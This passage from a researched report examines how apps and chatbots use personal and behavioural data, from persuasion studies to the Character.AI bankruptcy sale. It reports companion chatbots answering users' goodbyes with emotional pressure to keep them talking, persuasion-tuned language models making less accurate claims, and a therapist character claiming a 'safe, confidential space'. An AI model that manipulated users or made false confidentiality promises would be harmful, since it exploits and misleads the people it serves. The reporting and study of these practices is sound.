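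In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues accepted that Facebook's software could distort experiments of this kind, but argued that it was unlikely to explain their pattern of results. To produce that pattern, the software would have had to favour the matching advert in both audiences, which a general preference for one advert would not do. The reply makes their conclusion more plausible but cannot replace random assignment. The size of the effect therefore remains uncertain, especially because the result of the largest experiment depended on a few hundred purchases.

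Matz and colleagues tested only two broad traits and sold ordinary products. They warned that a company could use the same method to aim online casino adverts at people with traits linked to problem gambling, and said it could also direct people with early signs of depression to professional help. They did not test either use.

### Why two studies of personalised AI disagree

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to one person during a conversation. Two large studies published in 2025 tested whether personal information makes a chatbot more persuasive, and their results appear to conflict.

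*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and Gallotti, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic information about the participant, which Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* lists as gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

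In the study, GPT-4 was the more persuasive side in 64.4% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, where chance would give 50%. Gizmodo misreported this as GPT-4 being "64.4% more persuasive".

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a statement before and after discussing political issues with one of the models. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information, including training a model to choose the replies most likely to persuade a particular person. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than 1 point.

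| | Salvi and Gallotti | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | GPT-4 with personal data against a human opponent without it | Language models with personal data against language models without it |
| Information about the person | Basic facts such as age and political affiliation | Existing opinion and reasons for it, plus, in some tests, nine facts about the person |
| People | 900 | 76,977 |
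| Main result | 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement | 0.43 percentage points more persuasion |

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing GPT-4 with people. GPT-4 may argue better than most people even without personal information, and the 81.2% figure includes that advantage. An earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports the results with and without personal data separately. GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3% without personal data, which was not statistically significant, and by 81.7% with it. Personal data therefore accounts for roughly a 50% rise in the odds, not 81%.

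The 50% and 0.43-point results also use different measures, so they are not directly comparable. A modest average change in opinion can produce a large change in the odds that someone moves in a particular direction.

Study size also matters. The earlier version used 150 debates per condition, and the published result has a very wide margin of error, from 26% to 161%. A study of that size tends to find a significant result only when chance makes the effect look large. Hackenburg and colleagues had enough people to measure a small effect precisely, and their result was consistent across methods. Their models also had an average of seven turns of conversation to learn about each person, so stored information may have added less.

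The larger study is therefore better evidence of how much personal data generally helps in a political argument, and the effect seems to be small. The ordinary instruction to be persuasive moved people by 8.34 points, and personal data added only about a twentieth of that. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points, and training some freely available models to choose the most persuasive reply added 2.32 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

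The results do not transfer easily to a behavioural model. People's political opinions are fairly public, and they have often heard the arguments before. A trigger pattern shows when someone is likely to act against their own plans, but neither study timed its messages to a bad night or tried to sell anything. In the larger study, training for persuasion mattered more than personal data, which is consistent with the therapy simulation. The incentive to exploit people may be more dangerous than the model of their behaviour, though the model would help target the exploitation.

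### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

Some companion apps use emotional pressure without needing a behavioural model of the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what happens when someone tries to leave. It first examined real conversations and found that between 11.5% and 23.2% included a goodbye, depending on the service. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. A goodbye is useful to a company that wants to keep people talking because it marks when they are about to stop.

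The researchers then tested six popular apps, five for AI companionship and one, Flourish, for wellness. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the app's chatbot and then sending a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
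| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five companion apps was 37.4%, or 31% with Flourish included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics made the chatbot seem hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the chatbot physically holding the user back.

To test whether manipulative farewells work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a normal farewell or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes.

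After a normal farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. After "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment, and many replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave.

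Hinting at one more thing, the tactic that kept people longest, also carried the least risk for the company. In a later experiment with 1,137 people, the hint made them no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others, while neediness and attempts to restrain the user provoked much more hostility. A company that measured only time spent and complaints would have good reason to choose the hint.

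The evidence that these messages change behaviour is direct, but the measured harm is small. People in the experiment lost about a minute of their time, not their savings or their health. The study also did not directly test the use of stored emotional data, because the researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations and the apps had no history to draw on. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a longer acquaintance did not seem necessary. But 15 minutes is very different from a year of nightly mood entries, and a plea such as "I need you" might work better on someone whose record shows they are lonely.

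The test also doesn't show what caused the messages. A company might have instructed its chatbot to keep people talking, or the language model might have learned to do so from users' reactions or copied the behaviour from fiction. The result for Flourish shows that a chatbot does not have to behave this way. Flourish had no paid extras at the time, so its maker had less to gain from keeping people online. But the result for one wellness app may not apply to others.

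### Prompts to trade and borrow

Many finance apps earn more when their users trade or borrow, and regulators have examined how the apps encourage this. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published an experiment in which more than 9,000 people used a mock trading app. People who received push notifications made 11% more trades than those using a plain version, and those who could earn entries to a prize draw made 12% more. The Ontario Securities Commission in Canada reported a similar experiment in 2022, in which people who earned almost worthless points for trading made 39% more trades.

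In these experiments, people traded on an imitation app, so they could not lose their own savings. In December 2020, Massachusetts took action against Robinhood, a real US trading app, accusing it of using game-like features and notifications to push inexperienced customers into frequent trading. Robinhood settled in January 2024 for $7.5 million.

Regulators have objected to similar pressure in lending. In a 2020 review of high-cost lenders, the FCA criticised firms whose marketing, websites and apps encouraged existing customers to borrow more. In 2024 the FTC sued Dave, an American app that offers small cash advances to people who are short of cash. It alleged that Dave added a "tip" to its charges by default and gave users the impression that the money would pay for meals for hungry children.

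These findings are direct evidence that prompts increase trading and that some lenders encourage customers to take on more debt. They don't show whether stored moods make the prompts work better. In the trading experiments, everyone in a group received the same kind of prompt, regardless of mood.

A company with a behavioural model could time its offers more carefully. If Denise's budgeting app also offered cash advances, it could suggest one after 11 p.m. on a night when she had logged a low mood and her balance was nearly gone. The FCA's results suggest that some users would respond to a notification at any hour. A company could use an ordinary marketing test to find out how many more would respond when they were low and short of money, without publishing the result.

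## Can the same records protect vulnerable users?

A company that can time a loan offer to Denise's worst nights can also offer her help on those nights, such as a card lock. A betting company could stop sending bonuses to a customer who is falling into debt, and a chatbot could detect when a user has sounded more hopeless each week for a month.

The possibility of protecting vulnerable users is also an argument for keeping detailed records, because an app that knows less about its users may fail the ones in most trouble. Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, makes a similar argument for giving betting companies access to credit data. The strength of the argument depends on how well the protective measures work and how much data each one needs.

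### Messages timed to moments of risk

The best-studied method is the just-in-time adaptive intervention. The app tries to detect when someone is vulnerable, such as when a smoker has a craving, and sends support at that moment. *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* explains that the person must also be able and willing to use the help.

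*Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions for improving mental health* (von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025) is the best summary of the evidence on mood. This meta-analysis combined 22 trials with 2,045 people, in programmes that lasted six and a half weeks on average. The benefit was 0.15 standard deviations, so the average person with the app ended up better off than about 56% of the comparison group (50% would mean no effect). The apps slightly reduced symptoms such as depression and anxiety, but made no measurable difference to positive wellbeing.

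von Lützow and colleagues also report a larger effect, 0.65, one to six months later. That figure compares users with their own starting point, and people often join such programmes when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Only eight of the 23 programmes in the review adapted to the user's changing state. The others used simpler rules, such as fixed times, so the review is weak evidence that good timing produces the benefit.

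The evidence on quitting smoking is more encouraging. Smart-T, an app for people trying to quit, asks them several times a day about cravings, stress, alcohol and whether they have cigarettes to hand. It uses the answers to estimate the risk of a lapse and immediately sends a tailored message. When the risk is high, it suggests nicotine gum or a lozenge.

In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues (2025) gave 454 American smokers either Smart-T or QuitGuide, a general quitting app from the US National Cancer Institute. Both groups could also get free nicotine replacement. After 26 weeks, 16.4% of the Smart-T group reported a week without smoking and passed a breath test, compared with 10.0% of the QuitGuide group, or about one extra person for every 16 given Smart-T. The margin of error only just excluded no effect. Smart-T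 was also ahead on two stricter measures, a month without smoking and no smoking since the quit date, but chance could explain those differences.

Smart-T may have done better for reasons other than timing. Its users ordered more nicotine replacement, and most of them used a button in the app to call a counsellor. People offered an app also did better in a smaller British smoking trial, but the results don't show whether timing was the reason. In *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, 12 of the 104 people offered the Quit Sense app (11.5%) had stayed off cigarettes at six months, compared with three (2.9%) of those who received only a link to a health service website.

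Results for drinking are mixed. In *Effects, Acceptability, and Use of a Dynamically Tailored Mobile What Do You*, van Keulen, Voogt and colleagues (2026) tested a Dutch app that gave young people who drank heavily 17 weeks of support tailored to their daily reports. The app group drank less than the comparison group only in the first week, but felt more motivated and more confident about cutting down. By week 33, 96% of participants had dropped out. The comparison group, which reported its drinking but got no advice, also cut down, so keeping a record may itself have helped.

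A simpler programme did better. *Ecological momentary assessments and interventions for youth substance use across clinical settings* describes a trial of 765 young adults, recruited through emergency departments, that used text messages for 12 weeks. On Thursdays the system asked about their weekend drinking plans and replied with feedback, and on Sundays it asked how much they had drunk. At three months, those who got feedback were more likely than the comparison group to report no binge drinking. The trial relied on participants' own reports, but the programme needed only two short exchanges a week.

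More data might still improve the timing. *Leveraging Mobile Phone Sensors, Machine Learning, and Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Predict* found that phone sensors alone can predict binge drinking three to six hours ahead, early enough for an app to send a message before alcohol affects the person's judgement. But a good prediction does not guarantee that the message will work. A meta-analysis, *Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* (2023), found that these programmes worked about equally well whether they collected data automatically or asked users questions.

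### Gambling companies and banks

Betting companies in Britain already have to watch for signs of harm, such as changes in how much and how long a customer gambles. Sky Betting's checks missed RTM because the company knew how much he spent but not whether he could afford it.

Since August 2024, online gambling companies have also had to run a financial vulnerability check on customers whose net deposits (money paid in minus money withdrawn) reach a threshold within 30 days. The threshold was £500 at first and is now £150. The check uses public records of bankruptcies, court judgments over unpaid debts and formal debt arrangements.

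The first results come from two of the regulator's own staff, Webster and Sutcliffe (2026), who asked companies that serve about 90% of Britain's online gamblers how the £500 rule was working for *Financial vulnerability checks*. In the first three months, the companies checked 7% of active accounts on average, and 78% of the results came back within ten minutes. Most companies agreed that the checks gave them useful information and often led them to contact customers earlier.

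These results come almost entirely from the companies being regulated, and they measure the process rather than whether customers lost less money. Webster and Sutcliffe call the findings initial and have yet to report on the £150 threshold, which affects many more people. The Canary describes a study of bank records from more than 243,000 British gamblers, about a quarter of whom would have triggered a check at that level within a year.

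Public records also miss people who have fallen behind on their bills but have not yet reached court. The Gambling Commission therefore plans a second measure, the financial risk assessment, which uses data from credit reference agencies. *Financial risk assessments update* (Rhodes, 2026) says the company would receive an overall risk rating and four facts: defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears and whether the customer has a debt management plan. The company could not use this information for commercial purposes.

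In a pilot, the regulator found that high-spending gamblers were two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the previous year. Betting companies were not identifying or supporting all of those with these problems. This is the best evidence here that companies' existing harm detection misses people, though it comes from the body that proposed the new checks. The pilot affected no customers, so it tested whether credit data could identify people in difficulty but not whether identifying them helped.

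The industry's trade body objects that the agencies' results were inconsistent, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*. Rhodes accepts that the results sometimes differ but thinks the most likely error is understating a customer's difficulties. The research organisation NatCen is due to report on the wider gambling reforms by the end of 2026. The regulator planned to confirm the start date for the first assessments at the end of the year, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*.

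Banks can take a simpler approach that doesn't need a prediction or a behavioural model. A card payment carries a code for the type of business that receives it, so a bank can let customers block every payment with a gambling code. Many British banks offer this, and often make the customer wait two or three days before the block comes off, so that an urge has time to pass. Customers may still be able to gamble with cash, a bank transfer or a card from another bank. A bank that counted only refused payments would not know how often that happened, so a proper evaluation would have to follow people across all their accounts.

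### Crises that build over several conversations

A chatbot that assesses each conversation separately can miss a crisis that develops slowly. Suppose a user mentions one week that he has stopped sleeping, and the next that he no longer answers his sister's calls. A week later he asks how to find his dog a new home. Each message has an ordinary explanation, but together they are a reason to ask how he is.

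To connect a user's remarks across conversations, the chatbot needs some persistent memory. Its software could write a short safety note when it finds a warning sign, give the note to the language model at the start of the next chat, and delete it after a few weeks if nothing else happens. Privacy settings can prevent this. Claude leaves health out of its memory unless the user chooses otherwise, so by default it might begin the third conversation without a record of the remarks in the first two. ChatGPT's background process is more likely to keep the remarks, but a summary meant to make replies more relevant may leave out details that matter for safety.

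Detection would still be hard. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. At that rate, even a detector that was right 95% of the time would be wrong in about 94% of its alerts, so the chatbot's response has to suit people who are fine. A gentle question or a helpline number would be a minor inconvenience to them, while an unexpected visit from the police could do real harm. The study by Sharma and colleagues does not show how often a crisis builds up over several conversations, or whether a chatbot with memory would catch it sooner.

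### Would less data harm the people most at risk?

The protective measures differ widely in what they need to know.

| Measure | History it needs | Identity it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Timed messages about smoking or drinking | Answers from the same day or week | A phone number or email address |
| Bank block on gambling | None | The existing bank account |
| Financial vulnerability check | Public records of serious debt | Enough to match the customer to those records |
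| Financial risk assessment | Defaults, arrears and debt plans | A verified identity |
| Signs of declining ability to manage money | Years of bank activity | The existing bank account |
| Chatbot that notices a growing crisis | Recent weeks of conversation | None to suggest a helpline, but a name or location to send help |

Only the last two measures depend on a long or detailed record of behaviour. For timed messages, *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 programmes and found that 55% relied entirely on self-reported data. An app could make many of these decisions on the user's own phone. The Dutch drinking app identified its users only by email address. It failed to reduce drinking, but the trial gives no evidence that collecting names would have helped.

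Checks that look people up in outside records require knowing who they are. Frudd notes in *Gambling Commission provides post-Pilot update on financial risk assessments* that some betting companies had let customers register with an initial instead of a full name. Evans (2026), in *Gambling Commission warns poor ID checks undermined FRA pilot scheme*, reported that incomplete or inaccurate details were a key reason the pilot could not match some customers to their credit records. Allowing anonymous gambling would protect people's privacy but make these checks impossible.

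The argument for more data is strongest for people like RTM. He lost £46,000 over ten years, or about £380 a month if he lost it steadily. That would have triggered today's £150 check, but the check would have found nothing unless he had a court judgment or a formal debt arrangement. Even after the full rollout, only net deposits of more than £1,000 in a day or £3,000 in 90 days will trigger a credit assessment, with lower limits for people under 25. RTM lost an average of about £1,100 every 90 days. Rhodes defends the high thresholds by arguing that credit data is too sensitive for companies to see when customers spend less. The thresholds protect the privacy of millions of customers, but a poor gambler may lose everything he has without triggering an assessment.

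RTM's case is also evidence against the argument. Sky Betting already kept a detailed behavioural model of him. The company flagged unusually heavy gambling to improve its offers, and staff could have used the same flag to ask customers whether they were all right. To protect him, the company also needed to find out whether he could afford his losses, and to act on what it already knew. A larger behavioural model would not have guaranteed that it did either.

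High spenders bring in a large share of gambling revenue, which may discourage companies from protecting them. Rhodes expects the assessments to reduce that revenue, mainly because high spenders in financial difficulty will spend less. In the early stages, however, the Gambling Commission will not punish a company for failing to act on an assessment, provided the company meets its existing duties (*Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach*, 2026). A customer could therefore give up some privacy without getting any help. A bank has less to lose when a customer stops gambling, and a block that the customer switches on works even if the bank hasn't noticed a problem.

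### The costs of protective monitoring

False alarms and clumsy responses affect people who don't need protection. Webster and Sutcliffe found that some companies reacted automatically to a single court judgment, which can result from a small or disputed bill. They reminded these companies that a judgment did not require them to stop the customer's account. A few companies reported complaints or worried that customers would move to a competitor. The regulator also wants to know whether any support that follows shifts people to illegal sites, which may have no checks.

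Frequent questions can be a burden too, and asking someone about cravings might trigger one. Triggered cravings seem to have been uncommon in the Smart-T trial. When Hébert and colleagues asked participants whether the questions had ever made them want to smoke, the average answer was about 1 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (always). But only people who stayed to the end were asked, and anyone who found the questions unbearable had probably left.

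People may also stop telling the truth. In the same trial, 129 people reported a week without smoking, but breath tests confirmed only 60 of these reports. Some of the others may have missed the test or breathed in smoke from another source. Still, they had little obvious reason to lie, because the researchers paid them for answering questions, not for quitting. A gambler who expects the company to limit his account has a much stronger reason to hide his debts. Companies told Webster and Sutcliffe that they valued the checks partly for revealing what customers would not normally disclose.

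The same could happen with a wellness app or chatbot. If Denise learned that three low scores in a row would send an alert to her sister, she might start logging a 3 on nights when she felt like a 1. The app would then fail to alert her sister when it should, and Denise would lose an accurate record of her moods.

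## What happens to the records in a breach, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy?

If Denise keeps logging her moods honestly, her app will eventually hold years of them. When she signed up, she could judge the company only as it was then. Its security may later weaken, a court may order it to keep data it would normally erase, or it may go bankrupt and put its records up for sale. Unless she erases her data before any of this happens, the company will still hold it.

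The risk grows with time. If, for illustration, there were a 3% chance each year that a theft, court order or forced sale exposed her record, the chance of at least one exposure would be 14% after five years and 26% after ten. Nobody knows the real figure, which probably differs a great deal between a large bank and a young start-up. The record also grows, so a theft in the tenth year would reveal far more about her than a theft in the first.

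### The Vastaamo blackmail

Vastaamo, a private company, ran about 25 psychotherapy clinics in Finland and also treated patients for the public health service. Its database held therapists' notes alongside patients' names, contact details and national identity numbers. A hacker copied it in November 2018, and someone broke in again in March 2019. Patients did not learn of either intrusion until October 2020.

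The blackmailer first demanded 40 bitcoin, then worth about €450,000, from Vastaamo. When the company did not pay, he started publishing the records of 100 patients a day on a site reachable only through anonymising software. Then he emailed patients, demanding €200 in bitcoin from each, rising to €500 if they did not pay within a day, and threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. By then he had put the entire database online for a few hours, apparently by mistake, so paying could not have kept anyone's notes secret.

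The theft of therapy notes affected about 33,000 people, some of whom had finished therapy years earlier. In April 2024 a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki, who had earlier convictions for computer crimes, and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. The court counted 20,745 attempts at aggravated blackmail and 20 cases in which the victim had paid. The payments are a poor measure of the harm, because strangers could still read the notes of people who refused. Kivimäki denied the charges and appealed. In September 2025, after he had spent more than two years in detention, the Helsinki Court of Appeal released him before ruling on the appeal.

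Vastaamo went bankrupt in February 2021, and another provider took over its services. Ten months later Finland's data protection authority fined it €608,000. The authority found that the company had left the database poorly protected on a server connected to the internet, and had not reported a data theft that it must have known about by March 2019. In 2023 a district court gave the former chief executive a three-month suspended sentence for failing to protect the data, and he appealed the verdict.

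An investment firm bought a majority stake in the company in 2019, after the theft and more than a year before the blackmail, so some patients had confided in their therapists when the company had different owners.

Vastaamo held clinical notes, which are more detailed than most of what a wellness app stores. Finnish law also requires clinics to keep patient records for decades, while a mood-tracking app usually has no such duty. If the app still holds Denise's scores ten years after she stopped using it, that is because of the company's own policy.

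### A hijacked message from an investing app

Criminals can also profit from records less intimate than therapy notes. In January 2026 an attacker tricked their way into outside systems that Betterment, an American automated investing app, used for marketing and operations. The attacker then sent customers a message that appeared to come from Betterment and promised to triple any cryptocurrency they sent to a certain address.

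Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details have leaked, later listed about 1.4 million accounts affected by the Betterment breach. The stolen data included names, email addresses and locations and, for some customers, dates of birth and phone numbers. Betterment said the attacker had not got into anyone's investment account.

The app's name made the message believable, so the attacker did not need to know anything about a customer's character. A thief who also had Denise's trigger pattern could send her a message like that after 11 p.m. on a bad night. This is a guess, since there is no sign that anyone chose Betterment customers by mood. The break-in shows that a finance app's security also depends on the defences of its marketing suppliers, which customers never see.

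### A court order to keep deleted chats

A company can lose control of the records it stores even if its systems are secure. In 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and other publishers brought similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT conversations as evidence of whether it reproduced their articles. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete the chat.

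OpenAI normally erased deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to keep all such data until further notice, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. The order covered the free service and the ordinary paid plans, but not Enterprise customers. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and a more senior judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection in June.

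For more than four months, when users deleted a conversation about a miscarriage or a debt, it disappeared from their screens but OpenAI kept a copy. Most of these users had no connection with the newspapers and no say in the case.

In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement to end the arrangement, which let OpenAI resume its normal deletions for chats from 26 September onwards. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside and continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

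The publishers got a different set of conversations. They first asked for 120 million, then settled for a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then tried to hand over only the chats that matched a keyword search, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He considered users' privacy adequately protected because OpenAI would remove identifying details and the court had restricted who could see the material.

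Those conversations took place before the preservation order, and OpenAI would already have erased most of the ones that users had deleted, so the sample consisted mainly of chats that people had left in their accounts. The disclosure was narrower than some headlines suggested, and the publishers' lawyers were looking for copied articles, not users' secrets. But the case shows that a court can suspend a company's deletion promise for reasons unrelated to the people who relied on it.

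Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because people describe their jobs, towns and families. In Smalley's *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (2026), Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that detailed conversations over several months can identify someone even without a name. A lasting behavioural model reveals more than one conversation picked at random because it collects these details in one place.

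Someone who is in a lawsuit faces a more direct risk. In an American divorce, a husband's lawyer can ask the court to make his wife hand over relevant records, including those in her apps. If Denise were fighting over money, a table that matched her low moods with her shopping would interest the other side. She could not safely delete it, because people must preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit.

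A user's conversations with a licensed therapist have more legal protection than her conversations with an app. In 1996 the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege that generally lets patients keep what they tell a therapist out of federal cases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT had no equivalent protection.

### How US bankruptcy law treats personal data

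A bankrupt company can sell its customer records to pay its debts. The present American rules go back to the case of Toysmart, an online toy shop that failed in 2000 and offered its customer list for sale. The list included children's names and birthdays, which Toysmart had promised never to share. The FTC sued, and the list was never sold. A subsidiary of Disney, Toysmart's majority shareholder, paid $50,000 to have it destroyed.

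Congress responded in 2005 by adding a privacy provision to section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which governs sales of a bankrupt company's assets. A court works through it in steps:

1. It looks at the privacy policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. If that policy did not prohibit passing personally identifiable information to unaffiliated buyers, the provision does not restrict the sale.
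2. If the policy did prohibit it, the company can still sell the data in a way that is consistent with the policy.
3. For any other sale, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The judge can then approve the sale after considering the circumstances, provided nobody has shown that it would break another law.

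The ombudsman is an independent expert who advises the judge on what customers could lose and how to reduce the loss. The judge does not have to follow the advice.

A company that promised its customers strong privacy faces more scrutiny in bankruptcy than one that promised little. The court looks at the privacy policy in force on the day of the filing, so a company that expects to fail can rewrite its policy a few months earlier, although a judge may ask whether customers got proper notice.

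The provision also suits customer lists better than behavioural models. The anoni.net community's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that the definition of personally identifiable information covers details someone provided to obtain a service, such as a name, address, email address or phone number, and other information that would let somebody identify or contact the person. A chat full of names and places probably qualifies. It is less clear whether an inferred trait would, since the user never provided it and it does not identify anyone by itself.

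Congress wrote separate bankruptcy rules for patients' records. A bankrupt health care business that cannot afford to store these records must try to notify patients and give them a year to claim their files before it destroys the records. A company whose chatbots are therapists in name only would probably not count as a health care business.

### Character.AI's users as an asset

Character.AI is an app on which people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, many of them created by other users. Some of these characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), and users discussed their mental health and relationships with them. When two consumer groups tested a therapist character, it promised that anything they shared would stay "just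 between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

The company behind the app, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal costs, the difficulty of making a profit and investors' worries about lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Families had sued over the suicides and self-harm of children who used the app, and 46 states and territories were investigating it.

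The records in the Character.AI asset sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Besides chats, they included IP addresses, location data and the company's internal risk scores for users it had flagged, according to *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026).

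Those scores are inferred traits, which the company probably created for safety reasons. A new owner can see from them which users are in trouble and may use them for other purposes.

Disney offered $20 million early on to license some of the company's technology, without any user data. The app, the AI models and the chats still needed a buyer.

### The dispute over the ombudsman

Two days after the filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. They set nine conditions for a buyer, including that it respect the choices of users who had opted out of certain uses of their data (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). On 5 November the company filed the standard contract for bidders, which contained none of the nine conditions (Rijo, *Character.ai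 sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

In late October the US Trustee asked for a privacy ombudsman, and the states joined the request. The company argued that an ombudsman was unnecessary because its privacy policy on the filing date allowed it to transfer user data in a sale, so the restrictions in section 363 did not apply. It also said it was short of money and could not support a much longer process, though it would accept an ombudsman in appropriate circumstances.

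The company can reasonably argue that its policy gave notice that a new owner might get users' data, at least to anyone who read as far as the clause on business transfers. In a version dated August 2025, which the anoni.net community found in an archive, that clause said the company "may disclose certain information" in a merger or a sale of assets. Such clauses are common.

The states pointed to another line in the policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", which Constantin (2026) quotes in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. A lawyer can read the promise as covering everyday business and the transfer clause as an exception for the sale of the whole company, but an ordinary reader could easily have taken "we do not sell" to cover both. The US Trustee called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on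 1 July 2026, while looking for a buyer. He wanted the company to produce earlier versions and explain how it had told users about the changes.

Smalley reports that, according to the US Trustee's filing, a therapist chatbot asked about privacy described itself as a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without permission. This answer may carry little weight under section 363 because it was improvised and is not a privacy policy, but it is probably the only privacy statement that many users have read.

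At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections to the auction rules. He did not require an ombudsman, though he strongly encouraged the company to consider one. The only named bidder then was Disney, which was not buying user data. On 14 November the company picked a bidder whose purchase included user data. Within days the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, according to Nguyen (2026) in *Keeping Kids Safe*. The argument over what the policy allowed was still unsettled, and she had less than three weeks before the hearing on the sale.

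### An unknown buyer and its contract

The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was formed in Delaware one day before Character Technologies chose it, and it offered $10 million. Character Technologies asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, but the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only on condition that the backer be named (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Had the court granted the request, millions of people would not have known who was behind the new owner of their conversations.

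Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) examines the sale contract signed on 16 November. The buyer wanted a court order that would let it receive the chats without users being asked for consent again, protect it from claims over past conversations and impose no duties it had not accepted. Character Technologies made promises in the contract about consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after closing.

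The states said this meant the buyer could ignore the old privacy policy and refuse requests to delete data. But Saubestre said the old policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a change, which some might do in return for an incentive. Both may be right, since the states were describing the contract and Saubestre may have been thinking of general consumer law. The old policy would be much easier for users to enforce if the judge wrote it into the sale order.

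The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats, according to Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026). Other companies do want records like these. Smalley reports that Google offered Spirit Airlines, another bankrupt company, $10 million for employees' personal data to train its models.

### The result of the auction

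Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The winning bid was worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. As of 5 December, Judge Shannon had not decided whether to approve either sale, and he will consider both on 7 and 8 December.

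The company denied that the deal was a sale of user data to a data buyer. It said that Smirks and Pangs would keep the platform running, and that the chats were being transferred so that users could still reach their accounts and characters. This argument has some merit because, in Nissenbaum's terms, a chat that stays inside the service where someone wrote it breaks fewer norms than one that goes to an advertiser. Some users would also be upset to lose years of conversations if the platform closed. But the argument depends on what the buyer does later, and the November contract left that open.

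The company also said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to the buyer. This was a large concession to the states, but it leaves three gaps:

- **Users who have grown up.** Someone who was 16 in the autumn of 2024 is now an adult, and their old chats appear to be part of the sale. The states had asked the court to exclude conversations that people had as minors, whatever their age today.
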